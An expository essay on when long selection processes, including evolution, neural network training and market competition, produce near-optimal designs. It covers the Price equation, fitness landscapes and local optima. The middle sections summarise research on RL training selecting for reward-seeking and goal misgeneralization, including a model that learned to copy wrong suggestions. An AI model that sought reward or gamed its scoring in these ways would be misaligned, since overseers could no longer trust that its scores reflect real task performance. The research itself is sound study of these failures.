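# When long optimization implies near-optimality and when it does not

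## The argument that long selection produces near-optimal results

A selection process repeatedly produces variants and keeps or strengthens those that score better. Examples include biological evolution, the training of neural networks, and competition among firms. People often reason that if such a process has worked on something for a long time, the result must be close to the best possible.

Because the albatross's ancestors glided for millions of years, a zoologist may conclude that no other wing shape would serve the bird much better. An engineer whose network has trained for a million steps, and whose error is barely falling any more, may conclude that it predicts about as well as a network of its size can. In economics, the usual example is an old firm, such as a shipping company that has survived a century of price competition and so presumably moves freight about as cheaply as anyone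 could.

The argument goes back to Darwin, who wrote in *The Origin of Species* (1859) that because natural selection works for the good of each being, "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to ...". It has also had some success in science. In *Convex Optimization*, a course on mathematical optimization, Boyd and Vandenberghe mention models in which an organism maximizes its reproductive success or a cell's reaction rates maximize its growth. They call these models very crude but say they often work very well.

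### How the four processes select

In evolution, the variants come from errors and reshuffling in the copying of genes. Darwin's argument needed only variation "however slight", inheritance, and the birth of more offspring than can survive. Offspring whose differences help them survive and breed pass those differences on. In the simplest case, an organism that reproduces asexually, suppose carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s offspring for each one that non-carriers leave, where s is the mutation's selection coefficient. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers is then multiplied by 1 + s every generation. A mutation spreads or disappears according to its current effect, regardless of what it might have led to later.

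A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often billions of them. Developers train most networks by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program draws a random batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is higher the worse the network's answers are. It works out by calculus how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and then moves all of them a small step downhill:

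θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is its slope with respect to every parameter, and η is the step size. The variants are the parameter settings within a small step of the current one, rather than a population of rival networks, and the slope gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest. SGD therefore wastes far fewer trials than mutation does, but it too selects changes only for their immediate effect.

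Reinforcement learning (RL) is useful where nobody can supply the right answer but a person or program can score an attempt. The agent acts partly at random, and its different attempts are the variants. In the simplest version, the training program compares the reward R for an action a with an average reward b, and adds η(R − b)∇log π(a) to the parameters, where π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to that action. This makes an action more likely if it earned more than the average and less likely if it earned less. The program makes no such update for an action that the agent never tries.

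Firms vary because managers try new products and methods, copy each other imperfectly, or change something by accident. Profitable firms can expand and attract imitators, while firms that keep losing money shrink or close. Selection among traders works through capital, with the same arithmetic as selection among genes. If two traders start with equal sums and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 5%, the better trader controls about 72% of their combined money after twenty years. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used this kind of argument around 1950 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Markets differ from evolution in that much of the variation is deliberate, and an imitator may resemble the original firm only loosely.

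Some theorists hope for results that cover all of these cases at once. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth asks which kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability would each tend to produce.

### What "near-optimal" means

To call a design optimal is to compare it with other designs. Boyd and Vandenberghe call a candidate feasible if it satisfies the constraints of the problem, and optimal if no feasible candidate scores better. Skaf and Boyd (2010), in *Techniques for exploring the suboptimal set*, allow a tolerance, and study all the feasible points whose score lies within ε of the best. Write F for the feasible set and f for a score where higher is better. A design x is then near-optimal when

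f(x) ≥ f(y) − ε for every y in F.

The claim has no definite content until somebody fixes ε, F and f.

Whether a gap ε counts as small depends on what is being optimized. A shipping company that burns 1% more fuel than the best possible company is doing well, but a strain of bacteria that leaves 1% fewer offspring per generation than its rival is being displaced, since its numbers relative to the rival halve about every 69 generations. Two designs can also score almost equally and look nothing alike, so we can infer little about a design from a small gap in score. Skaf and Boyd give methods for estimating how much near-optimal designs vary.

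The choice of F often determines whether a trait counts as near-optimal, before anyone measures anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes a school of biologists who consider most traits "locally optimal", meaning superior to any alternative that would not require redefining the organism. That set of alternatives is rather small, and Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habits of thought behind this view in a 1979 paper. Darwin at times used an even smaller set. In a passage available at Darwin Online, he wrote that natural selection tends only to make each being as perfect as its rivals in the same country, or slightly more so. He added that the native species of New Zealand were perfect compared with one another but were rapidly giving way to plants and animals from Europe.

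Mathematicians use "local" differently, to refer to distance. A local optimum is the best point within some radius of itself. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of minimizing x³ − 3x. At x = 1 the function equals −2, and a small move in either direction raises it. But at x = −3 it equals −18, and further left it falls without limit. In convex problems, which roughly have the shape of a single bowl, every local optimum is the best point overall, because if a better point existed anywhere, a short step straight towards it would already be an improvement. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. According to the Boyd and Vandenberghe course, the local methods that engineers use for it "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is".

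Finally, a design may have several scores. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The designs that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. There are typically many of them, so a design on the front need not be close to the best on any particular score.

An invented set of water pumps shows how far these senses can come apart.

| Pump | Litres per minute | Watts | Shortfall in flow from best piston | Shortfall in flow from best pump | On the Pareto front |
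|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small piston | 80 | 400 | 20% | 60% | yes |
| Medium piston | 99 | 500 | 1% | 50.5% | yes |
| Large piston | 100 | 700 | 0% | 50% | no |
| Extra-large piston | 94 | 950 | 6% | 53% | no |
| Turbine | 200 | 650 | (not a piston) | 0% | yes |

Suppose a workshop changes the piston by one size at a time and keeps whichever pump moves more water. It will arrive at the large piston and stay there, since both neighbouring sizes move less water. The large piston is optimal for flow among the piston pumps, but it moves half as much water as the best of all five pumps. It is also not on the Pareto front, because the turbine moves more water on less power. The small piston is on the front because it draws the least power, although it moves the least water.

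### The six premises

With the terms fixed, we can say what someone has to assume in order to get from long selection to a near-optimal result.

1. The process selects for the quantity in question. If a farmer breeds for eggs, generations of breeding are evidence about eggs and hardly any about flavour.
2. The steps of the process can reach the better variants. The workshop's steps could not reach the turbine.
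3. Selection outweighs chance. An animal with a slightly better gene may die in a flood before it breeds, and if the advantage is small enough such accidents decide the gene's fate.
4. There has been enough time, which means enough rounds of variation and selection. Years as such do not count.
5. The objective and the environment have held still, at least for as long as it takes the process to catch up with them.
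6. The feasible set is the one we care about. "Best among the animals on this island" is of little use to somebody who wants to know about the best possible animal.

Of these premises, the length of the process bears directly only on the one about time. A longer process is slightly more likely to reach distant variants, since rare combinations eventually turn up. But it can make stability less likely, because conditions have more time to change. Length doesn't show whether the process selects for the right quantity or whether F is the right set. If a premise fails, the result may still be excellent, but its history alone is not a reason to believe so.

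### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the inference into a test for proposed human enhancements, meaning medical interventions that improve a function beyond its normal healthy range or add a new one. In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask, if the proposed change would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They compare evolution to a surpassingly great engineer, then look for places where the comparison fails, because human engineers, though less capable, might do better there.

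The default assumption is therefore that a trait is near-optimal, and anyone who proposes changing it needs a reason to think otherwise. If they find none, they should suspect that the change has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which researchers engineered to have better memories but which were also more sensitive to pain. Critics objected that the test assumes too much optimality in nature. The reply is that overrating evolution only makes the test raise more false alarms, so a proposal that still passes deserves more confidence. This seems right as advice to a cautious doctor, but it is less useful for estimating how close humans are to the optimum, because a deliberately strict test does not measure the gap.

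The challenge has three kinds of answer, and each denies one or more of the six premises. Altered tradeoffs means that evolution struck a balance suited to an environment we no longer live in. Evolutionary incapacity means that a trait would have raised fitness even in that environment, but evolution did not produce it because of a fundamental inability, a local optimum or a lag. Value discordance means that people want something other than fitness.

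| Answer | Example from the 2021 chapter | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tradeoffs | Cravings for high-calorie food, once useful, now promote obesity | Objective and environment have held still |
| Incapacity: fundamental inability | No animal grows diamond tooth enamel | Steps can reach the better variants |
| Incapacity: local optima | The appendix persists although it easily becomes infected | Steps can reach the better variants |
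| Incapacity: lags | Only about 35% of adults keep the ability to digest milk sugar | There has been enough time |
| Value discordance | Contraception | The process selects for the quantity in question |

Diamond enamel could also go under the feasible set, since a biologist would leave it out of the comparison but a dentist with the right machine might include it. The appendix is a real case of evolution being stuck, if the paper's account is correct. People with smaller appendices get appendicitis more often, so gradual shrinking would have caused more deaths at every stage, and evolution could not remove the organ in one step.

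Adaptation can lag because the environment keeps changing as well as because time is short. On time alone, Bostrom and colleagues report that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. The growth rule for asexual organisms gives the same figure. But they describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that it helps only those who inherit two copies. A recessive mutation would take closer to ten million generations, because almost all the early copies are in individuals with only one copy, who get no benefit.

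A trait may fall short because chance overwhelmed a weak advantage. None of the three classes of incapacity in the 2021 scheme covers this case, so one premise of the argument has no corresponding class.

Brain size illustrates the challenge. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. Brain size correlates with cognitive capacity, at about 0.4 according to the 2021 chapter and 0.33 according to Bostrom and Sandberg. Suppose a treatment made the brain grow moderately more before birth. Our ancestors did not evolve that extra growth because food was often scarce, the growing brain competed with the mother for it, and a larger head had to pass through a birth canal whose size was limited by upright walking. Today most people in developed countries have plenty to eat, and surgeons can deliver a child by caesarean section. A compromise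 that was near-optimal for hunter-gatherers may therefore be a poor one for their descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg give the treatment a green light because the premise of a stable environment fails here.

How much weight the green light deserves depends on whether the need for calories and the difficulty of childbirth were the only drawbacks. Nobody has shown that they were, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that more than one drawback may have been enough on its own to keep a trait from changing. The benefit is also uncertain. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in cognitive capacity between people, and we can't infer from it what extra tissue would do for a particular child. Bostrom and colleagues are warier about drugs such as modafinil, which let people stay awake longer. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also has functions that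 scientists understand poorly, so we don't know what harm sleeping less would do.

Writers on AI safety apply the same inference to the choices of artificial agents. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general enough optimization should remove behaviour that leaves an agent worse off than some alternative it could compute easily. Coherence arguments link such behaviour to departures from expected-utility theory. In 2021, Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out a step-by-step version of the argument, which concludes that advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of one fixed measure of how good each outcome is.

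## What evolution and training actually select for

A farmer who breeds hens for eggs knows which trait they are selecting for. This is harder to tell in nature and in the training of neural networks, because a trait can spread by occurring together with another that selection favors. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how much selection changes the average of any trait, useful or not.

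### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ, which could be a wing length, or 1 or 0 for a trait that is present or absent. Let wᵢ be its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average, so that w averages 1. After one generation, the offspring of type i make up a fraction pᵢwᵢ of the population. If they differ from their parents by Δzᵢ on average, the new mean of the trait is E[w(z + Δz)], where E stands for the average over the parents. Subtracting the old mean, E[z], gives

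Δz̄ = E[wz] − E[z] + E[wΔz] = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz].

The last step works because Cov(w, z) = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] and E[w] = 1. The mean trait changes by the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, plus the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission.

*The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) describes a hypothetical contest in a habitat that holds two million individuals, half of an ancestral strain and half of an evolved strain that is 70% fitter. The contest ends with 740,740 ancestral and 1,259,260 evolved individuals, so the relative fitnesses are 0.741 and 1.259. If z is 1 for the evolved strain and 0 for the ancestral one, the selection term is 0.5 × 1.259 − 0.5, or about 0.13, and the evolved strain's share rises from 50% to 63%. If copying errors turned 5% of the evolved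 strain's offspring back into the ancestral type, the transmission term would be 0.5 × 1.259 × (−0.05), or about −0.03, and the share would reach only 60%.

The derivation doesn't require the trait to cause the fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives the example of the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began to breed in 1959. Belyaev selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Someone who didn't know this history might well look for an advantage in floppy ears. The paper also uses the long-tailed widowbird as an example, but it fits less well because the long tail itself helps males win mates. When Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to males' tails, those males won more mates.

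### Fisher's theorem and the stagnation paradox

If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term is Cov(w, w), the variance of fitness. R. A. Fisher published a result of this kind in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that natural selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents pass on gene by gene. A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that populations keep improving until the variation runs out.

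Kokko's two strains show why that reading is wrong. The variance of their relative fitness is 0.067. If each strain kept its initial fitness, the mean would rise from 1 to 1.067. But the habitat still holds only two million individuals, so each leaves exactly one successor on average, and the mean stays at 1. Both strains now do worse than before because the stronger competitor is more common. Once the ancestor has died out, the evolved strain will only replace itself, and an observer arriving then would see no sign of its 70% advantage.

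Kokko writes the general case as a sum of two changes:

W′(E′) − W(E) = [W′(E) − W(E)] + [W′(E′) − W′(E)].

W and W′ are the mean fitness of the ancestral and the evolved population, and E and E′ are the environments each population creates. Fisher's theorem covers only the first bracket, where the environment stays the same. Fisher called the loss in the second bracket a deterioration of the environment, by which he mostly meant that competitors had improved. Without this loss, the sharks and ginkgoes of the Triassic would have had to multiply absurdly slowly compared with those alive today. Kokko uses the term "stagnation paradox" for this combination of steady improvement against competitors and no lasting rise in the population's fitness.

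Richard Lenski's laboratory experiment on the gut bacterium *E. coli* began in 1988. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, as measured in competition with the ancestor. Kokko points out that evolved populations grown by themselves yielded fewer cells than the ancestor did, though the cells were larger. An engineer who wanted as many cells as possible would have done better to keep the original strain.

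The score that selection raises can also depend on how population growth is limited. According to Kokko, Mylius and Diekmann showed this in 1995. In a growing population, an early offspring counts for more than a late one because it joins a smaller population and makes up a larger share of it. If crowding instead cuts everyone's lifetime number of offspring by the same factor, early breeding loses this advantage, and selection favours having the most offspring over a lifetime. A biologist who calls an animal's age at first breeding near-optimal therefore has to say which of these conditions the animal lives under.

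### When success depends on rivals

Selection can also make the average score fall. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s. Two animals meet over food worth 2 units of fitness. Two doves share it. A hawk takes everything from a dove, but two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the food or suffering an injury that lowers its fitness by 4 units.

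| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, everyone gets a payoff of 1. A single hawk among them gets 2, so hawks spread. When hawks make up a fraction h of the population, a hawk gets 2 − 3h on average and a dove gets 1 − h. These are equal at h = ½, where both types get 0.5. The mean payoff is 1 − 2h², so it falls steadily as hawks spread. Once the population is evenly mixed it stays there, because whichever type becomes more common does worse than the other, and further generations of selection would not restore the original payoff of 1.

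Biologists call this frequency dependence, since the value of a behaviour depends on how many others show it. Each tree in a forest, for example, gains by growing taller than its neighbours, but when they all do it, the forest gets no more light, and the trees have put into trunks what could have gone into seeds. Kokko adds that crop breeders have raised yields by selecting for shorter plants. In a yeast experiment that Lenski describes, Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams found that a later strain could beat its immediate predecessor yet lose to an earlier one, as in rock, paper, scissors. Natural selection drove every replacement, but fitness fell over the long term.

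A long history of selection is evidence that an organism does well against the rivals it has had. How well the whole population does is a separate question, and for a trait like tree height, it would be a mistake to infer the answer from an organism's success against its rivals.

### Targets that move

Competitors are only one part of the environment that changes. Climate, food and disease change too, and a population that follows them will trail behind. Suppose the best beak length for a bird grows by 0.1 mm each generation, and selection closes 2% of whatever gap there is between the average beak and the best one. The gap widens until 2% of it equals 0.1 mm, which happens at 5 mm, and then it stays the same. In general the gap settles at

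lag = v / c,

where v is how far the optimum moves per generation and c is the fraction of the gap that selection closes. Time does not appear in the formula. After a million generations the birds are still 5 mm behind, and only a slower change, stronger selection or more heritable variation would bring them closer.

The human taste for high-calorie food, which Bostrom and colleagues used as an example, is this kind of lag after a sudden change. Neural networks can be in a worse position than the birds because developers often fix a network's parameters at release. This makes c zero, so any later change in the world adds to the gap.

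### Training as a selection process

The arithmetic of selection carries over to RL almost unchanged. Here the population consists of the actions that an agent might take. Suppose that in a certain situation it takes action a with probability

πₐ = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b),

a formula known as a softmax, with one adjustable parameter θₐ for each action. Let rₐ be the average reward for the action and r̄ the agent's average over all its actions. The slope of r̄ with respect to θₐ is πₐ(rₐ − r̄). Natural-gradient training corrects this slope for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, and after the correction θₐ simply rises at the rate rₐ − r̄. The probabilities then change as

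dπₐ/dt = πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

Biologists know this as the replicator equation. If πₐ is the share of a type in a population and rₐ is its fitness, the equation describes natural selection without mutation. As in Price's equation, the average value of any trait of the agent's actions changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with reward.

Most developers use ordinary gradients, which make rare actions slower to learn. With two actions, an ordinary gradient multiplies the speed above by 2π(1 − π). That halves it when the actions are equally likely and cuts it to about a fiftieth when the better one has a probability of 1%. The replicator equation also leaves out noise, and Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi caution that analyses of this kind often average away the randomness of training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration is a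 further limit, because it determines which behaviour the reward function evaluates.

The average reward rₐ covers only the situations that occur in training. An action that earns reward there becomes more likely, and so does whatever tends to accompany it. Soubki and colleagues tested this in a simulated policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended on an answer's hidden quality. They also gave some answers a label that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 updates, the label became more common when they had tied it to high quality and rarer when they had tied it to low quality.

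They then trained a small language model on arithmetic word problems and followed 15 features of its internal activity. The changes they calculated from Price's equation correlated at 0.98 with the changes they measured. Because the equation is true by definition once one knows how the probabilities changed, the close match shows only that they estimated its terms well from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them, since the covariance can be different after every update.

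### Varied training

Unlike the softmax formula, a real network uses the same parameters for every action in every situation, so a reward in one task also changes its behaviour in others. This affects which traits training selects. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a given trait more common. According to the framework, if developers make training more varied without adding compute, strategies that work across many environments gain an advantage. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how its work will be scored and acts to raise the score.

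A small calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among n games. One unit of training on a game raises the log-odds of a trick that works only in that game by 10, and raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by 1. A fraction k of the gain in reward-seeking carries over to each of the other games. Then in any one game reward-seeking gains more than the trick if

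1 + k(n − 1) > 10.

If k is 0.1, this happens with more than 91 games. With fewer, the tricks gain more. The total amount of training doesn't change which of them gains more, so training for longer on the same few games would only strengthen the tricks.

An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, examines this in more detail. It assumes that each attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not, that the agent could reach a perfect score either way, that it improves at each approach in proportion to how often it uses that approach, and that practice at one does not help the other. In simulations, the less likely reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking took over, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability. For this result, reward-seeking must also score better on average at first and carry over between environments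 at least as well as ordinary skill does.

These are strong conditions, and the write-up of the model describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic. Carry-over between tasks is the most doubtful point because, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* noted, skill at arithmetic also carries over, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training on varied tasks favours whatever is general, which may be competence rather than reward-seeking.

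### Good in training, poor after a shift

Two traits may go together so closely in training that selection cannot separate them. Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level, and it learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters.

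The agent kept its skills after the change but used them to get to the wrong place, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves and so had the same covariance with reward. Further training on those levels, however long, would have given the agent no reason to prefer the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

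Soubki and colleagues produced a similar failure in a language model in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a note that another person had suggested a certain answer. Only correct answers earned reward, regardless of the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, trained three copies of the model at each level, and then tested them on 512 questions with wrong suggestions.

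| Suggestions correct in training | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| no suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and the habit of following suggestions took over only when they were right more often than that. If suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that always copies them scores 90% in training, close to the 99% that models trained without suggestions reached by learning the arithmetic. The same habit scores 0% when every suggestion is wrong. The experiment is small, and at each accuracy level above 25%, the habit did not take over in some runs. The reward itself had no flaw, since it was given only for correct answers.

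*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) derives a similar result for a sandbox, a test environment in which only the task counts. Of all policies, selection there most favours one that always puts the task first, whatever objectives the agent was built with. In a human environment, where other things also matter, the same policy has infinite regret, the paper's measure of how far a policy falls short.

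### Scoring well and wanting the score

It is natural to say that the CoinRun agent wanted to go right. Some researchers expect heavily trained agents to want reward itself instead, while others think that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this computation need not refer to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a rule that makes a robot grab trash whenever its detector finds some in the middle of the picture. A robot with a good set of such rules could earn nearly all the available reward without representing reward internally. In the extreme case, as *Physics of RL* points out, the agent could memorize a good action for every training situation. Humans are a similar case,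 because evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want food and sex and use contraception.

The main counterargument is that reward-seeking earns reward in every training environment, provided the agent is capable enough and can work out how it will be scored, whereas a rule about trash helps only where there is trash. If the scoring has a flaw, a reward-seeker will also tend to find it, and will then outscore an agent that just does the task. *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward has arisen in language models without anyone training them to do it.

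Training will not necessarily produce a motivation just because it would score well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates how strongly training selects for a pattern from how likely the pattern was in the first place. When several motivations lead to the same behaviour in training, selection does not favour any of them over the others, so which one arises depends on how likely each was at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may also be able to change how likely each motivation is to arise. In inoculation prompting, for example, they explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Redwood Research suggests that this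 can help well-meaning motivations score almost as well as reward-seeking.

Evolution and gradient training also differ in a way that weakens the case for reward-seeking. An animal that misses an opportunity loses ground to rivals that take it, but a single network in training has no such rivals. If the network never tries a certain way of gaining reward, no update penalizes it for that, and its existing behavior partly determines what it tries. An agent could therefore keep a goal that earns it less reward than an alternative would, at least until it happens to try the alternative.

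## Local optima and the supply of better variants

Even a process that selects for exactly the right quantity may never produce a better design if each step towards that design makes things worse. This may be the case with the human appendix.

### Fitness landscapes and epistasis

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, which assigns each genotype a fitness and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. Fitness is height, so selection moves a population uphill. A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a peak, or local optimum. Wright feared that real landscapes have an enormous number of peaks, most of them low, and that populations would get stuck on the low ones.

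If each mutation always had the same effect, there would be only one peak, and a population could reach it by collecting the helpful mutations in any order. Extra peaks come from epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. In sign epistasis, a mutation helps in some genotypes and harms in others. In reciprocal sign epistasis, two mutations each reverse the other's effect. The first row of this invented example shows reciprocal sign epistasis between mutations A and B, with lowercase letters for the original versions.

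| | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mutation C | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| With mutation C | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Without C, either mutation alone lowers fitness by 0.02, but each raises fitness once the other is present. If these four genotypes were the whole landscape, ab and AB would both be peaks, with a valley between them.

In 2011 Poelwijk and colleagues proved that a landscape with several peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. Any path from one peak to another has a lowest genotype, from which one mutation leads up towards the first peak and another leads up towards the second. Unless these two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis, the double mutant is fitter than at least one of the single mutants, so the path can go through it and avoid the lowest genotype. Repeating this detour can't remove every low point, because a path between two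 peaks has to go down before it goes up. The detour must therefore fail at some point, and it can only fail where two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis.

The converse is false, as the second row of the table shows. With C available, a population can go from ab to AB by gaining C, then A, then B, and then losing C. Its fitness rises at every step, from 1.00 through 1.01, 1.03 and 1.04 to 1.05. The landscape now has a single peak, although A and B still show reciprocal sign epistasis when C is absent. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a landscape with very many loci (positions in the genome) can have a single peak even if almost every pair of loci shows reciprocal sign epistasis.

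### The NK model

Stuart Kauffman and others proposed the NK model in the late 1980s to study landscapes of adjustable ruggedness. In the version that Chen and Tang (2025) describe in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, a genome has N loci with two possible states each. Its fitness is a sum of N components,

F = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

and each component depends on the state of its own locus and of K others. The modeller draws the value of a component at random for every combination of those K + 1 states. A mutation at one locus therefore redraws about K + 1 of the N components.

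If K is 0, a mutation changes only one fitness component, so every locus has a best state regardless of the others and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, any mutation redraws every fitness component, so a genotype's fitness gives no information about its neighbours' fitness. Each genotype has N neighbours, and all N + 1 genotypes in this group are equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that a given genotype is a peak is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), or about 50,000 for 20 loci.

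In *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, Pahujani and Krug (2025) use this result to settle an old disagreement between Fisher and Wright. Wright held that fitness landscapes have many peaks. Fisher argued that a peak in many dimensions must be fitter than many neighbours, so almost every genotype has at least one fitter neighbour. With 20 loci, this is true of 20 genotypes in 21, but the remaining genotypes are still numerous enough to give the many peaks Wright described.

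Chen and Tang prove that when K grows in proportion to N, exponentially many genotypes have nearly the highest possible fitness but differ from each other at about half their loci. A population near the top could not move from one of these genotypes to another by small changes without losing fitness on the way.

### How long a valley takes to cross

A population of bacteria with genotype ab can reach AB even if no mutation like C provides another route. This occurs when a bacterium with only one of the two mutations (Ab or aB) happens to produce a descendant with both before its line dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling.

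Let n be the number of individuals, μ the mutation rate per locus, δ the disadvantage of a single mutant (0.02) and s the advantage of the double mutant (0.05). About 2nμ single mutants arise per generation, since either mutation can come first. A lineage that shrinks by 2% per generation contains on average 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 1/δ = 50 individuals over its whole existence. Each of them produces a double mutant with probability μ, and a double mutant escapes early accidental loss with probability of about s. The average waiting time in generations is therefore

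T ≈ δ / (2nμ²s).

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) derive this formula in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, without the 2 because they consider only one order of the mutations. For *E. coli*, μ is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a figure that Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) use in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. The table gives the wait for a 5% advantage by three routes, with years calculated at 2,400 generations a year, roughly the pace of Lenski's experiment.

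| Route | 100,000 bacteria | 100 million bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| One helpful mutation | 910,000 generations (380 years) | 910 generations (5 months) |
| Two mutations, each harmless alone | 2 billion (1 million years) | 7 million (3,000 years) |
| Two mutations, each costing 2% alone | 41 trillion (17 billion years) | 41 billion (17 million years) |

A long history could be enough for the larger population to cross the valley if conditions stay the same for 17 million years. The smaller population would have to wait longer than the age of the universe. The mutation rate matters even more than population size because it is squared in the formula. A mutation rate a thousand times higher would cut the smaller population's wait to about 17,000 years.

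In populations of fewer than about 900 individuals, the harmful intermediate is more likely to take over by chance before the better variant appears. For 100 individuals, the theory of Weissman and colleagues gives a wait of about eight billion generations, shorter than for 100 million individuals. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that splitting a large population into such small groups can speed up the crossing. Migration has to be rare enough for the groups to evolve separately, but common enough for the better variant to spread.

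### A landscape of 260,000 genotypes

Until recently, biologists could measure only small landscapes. In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations that together make an *E. coli* enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

Papkou and colleagues measured a far larger landscape. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene folA, which encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They grew the mixed bacteria with trimethoprim in six parallel cultures, counted each genotype by sequencing before and after, and calculated its fitness from the change. They obtained values for 261,382 of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible genotypes. In about 93% of these, the enzyme did not work. The connected landscape they then analysed contains 135,178 genotypes and 514 peaks,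 about as many peaks as they would expect if fitness were random.

Of these peaks, 408 are less fit than the ordinary gene, and only 74, or 14%, are high. Bacteria on the high peaks resist at least a hundred times as much trimethoprim as ordinary ones. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations that started from random genotypes and moved uphill one mutation at a time, and 76.5% reached a high peak, whereas Wright's fear would lead us to expect most to end up on low peaks. In a more realistic simulation of 2,600 populations, with competition between mutants and 100,000 generations, 73.1% reached a high peak, usually in fewer than 10,000 generations.

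The main reason is that the low peaks are hard to reach. Half of them have uphill paths from 28 genotypes or fewer, while a typical high peak has uphill paths from 69% of the genotypes in the landscape. All the high peaks have either aspartate or glutamate at a certain position in the enzyme. These amino acids are chemically similar and have similar DNA codes, so the high peaks can be reached from nearly all the same genotypes. In 78% of the simulated climbs that reached a high peak, the population first acquired one of these two amino acids and then improved the rest of the sequence.

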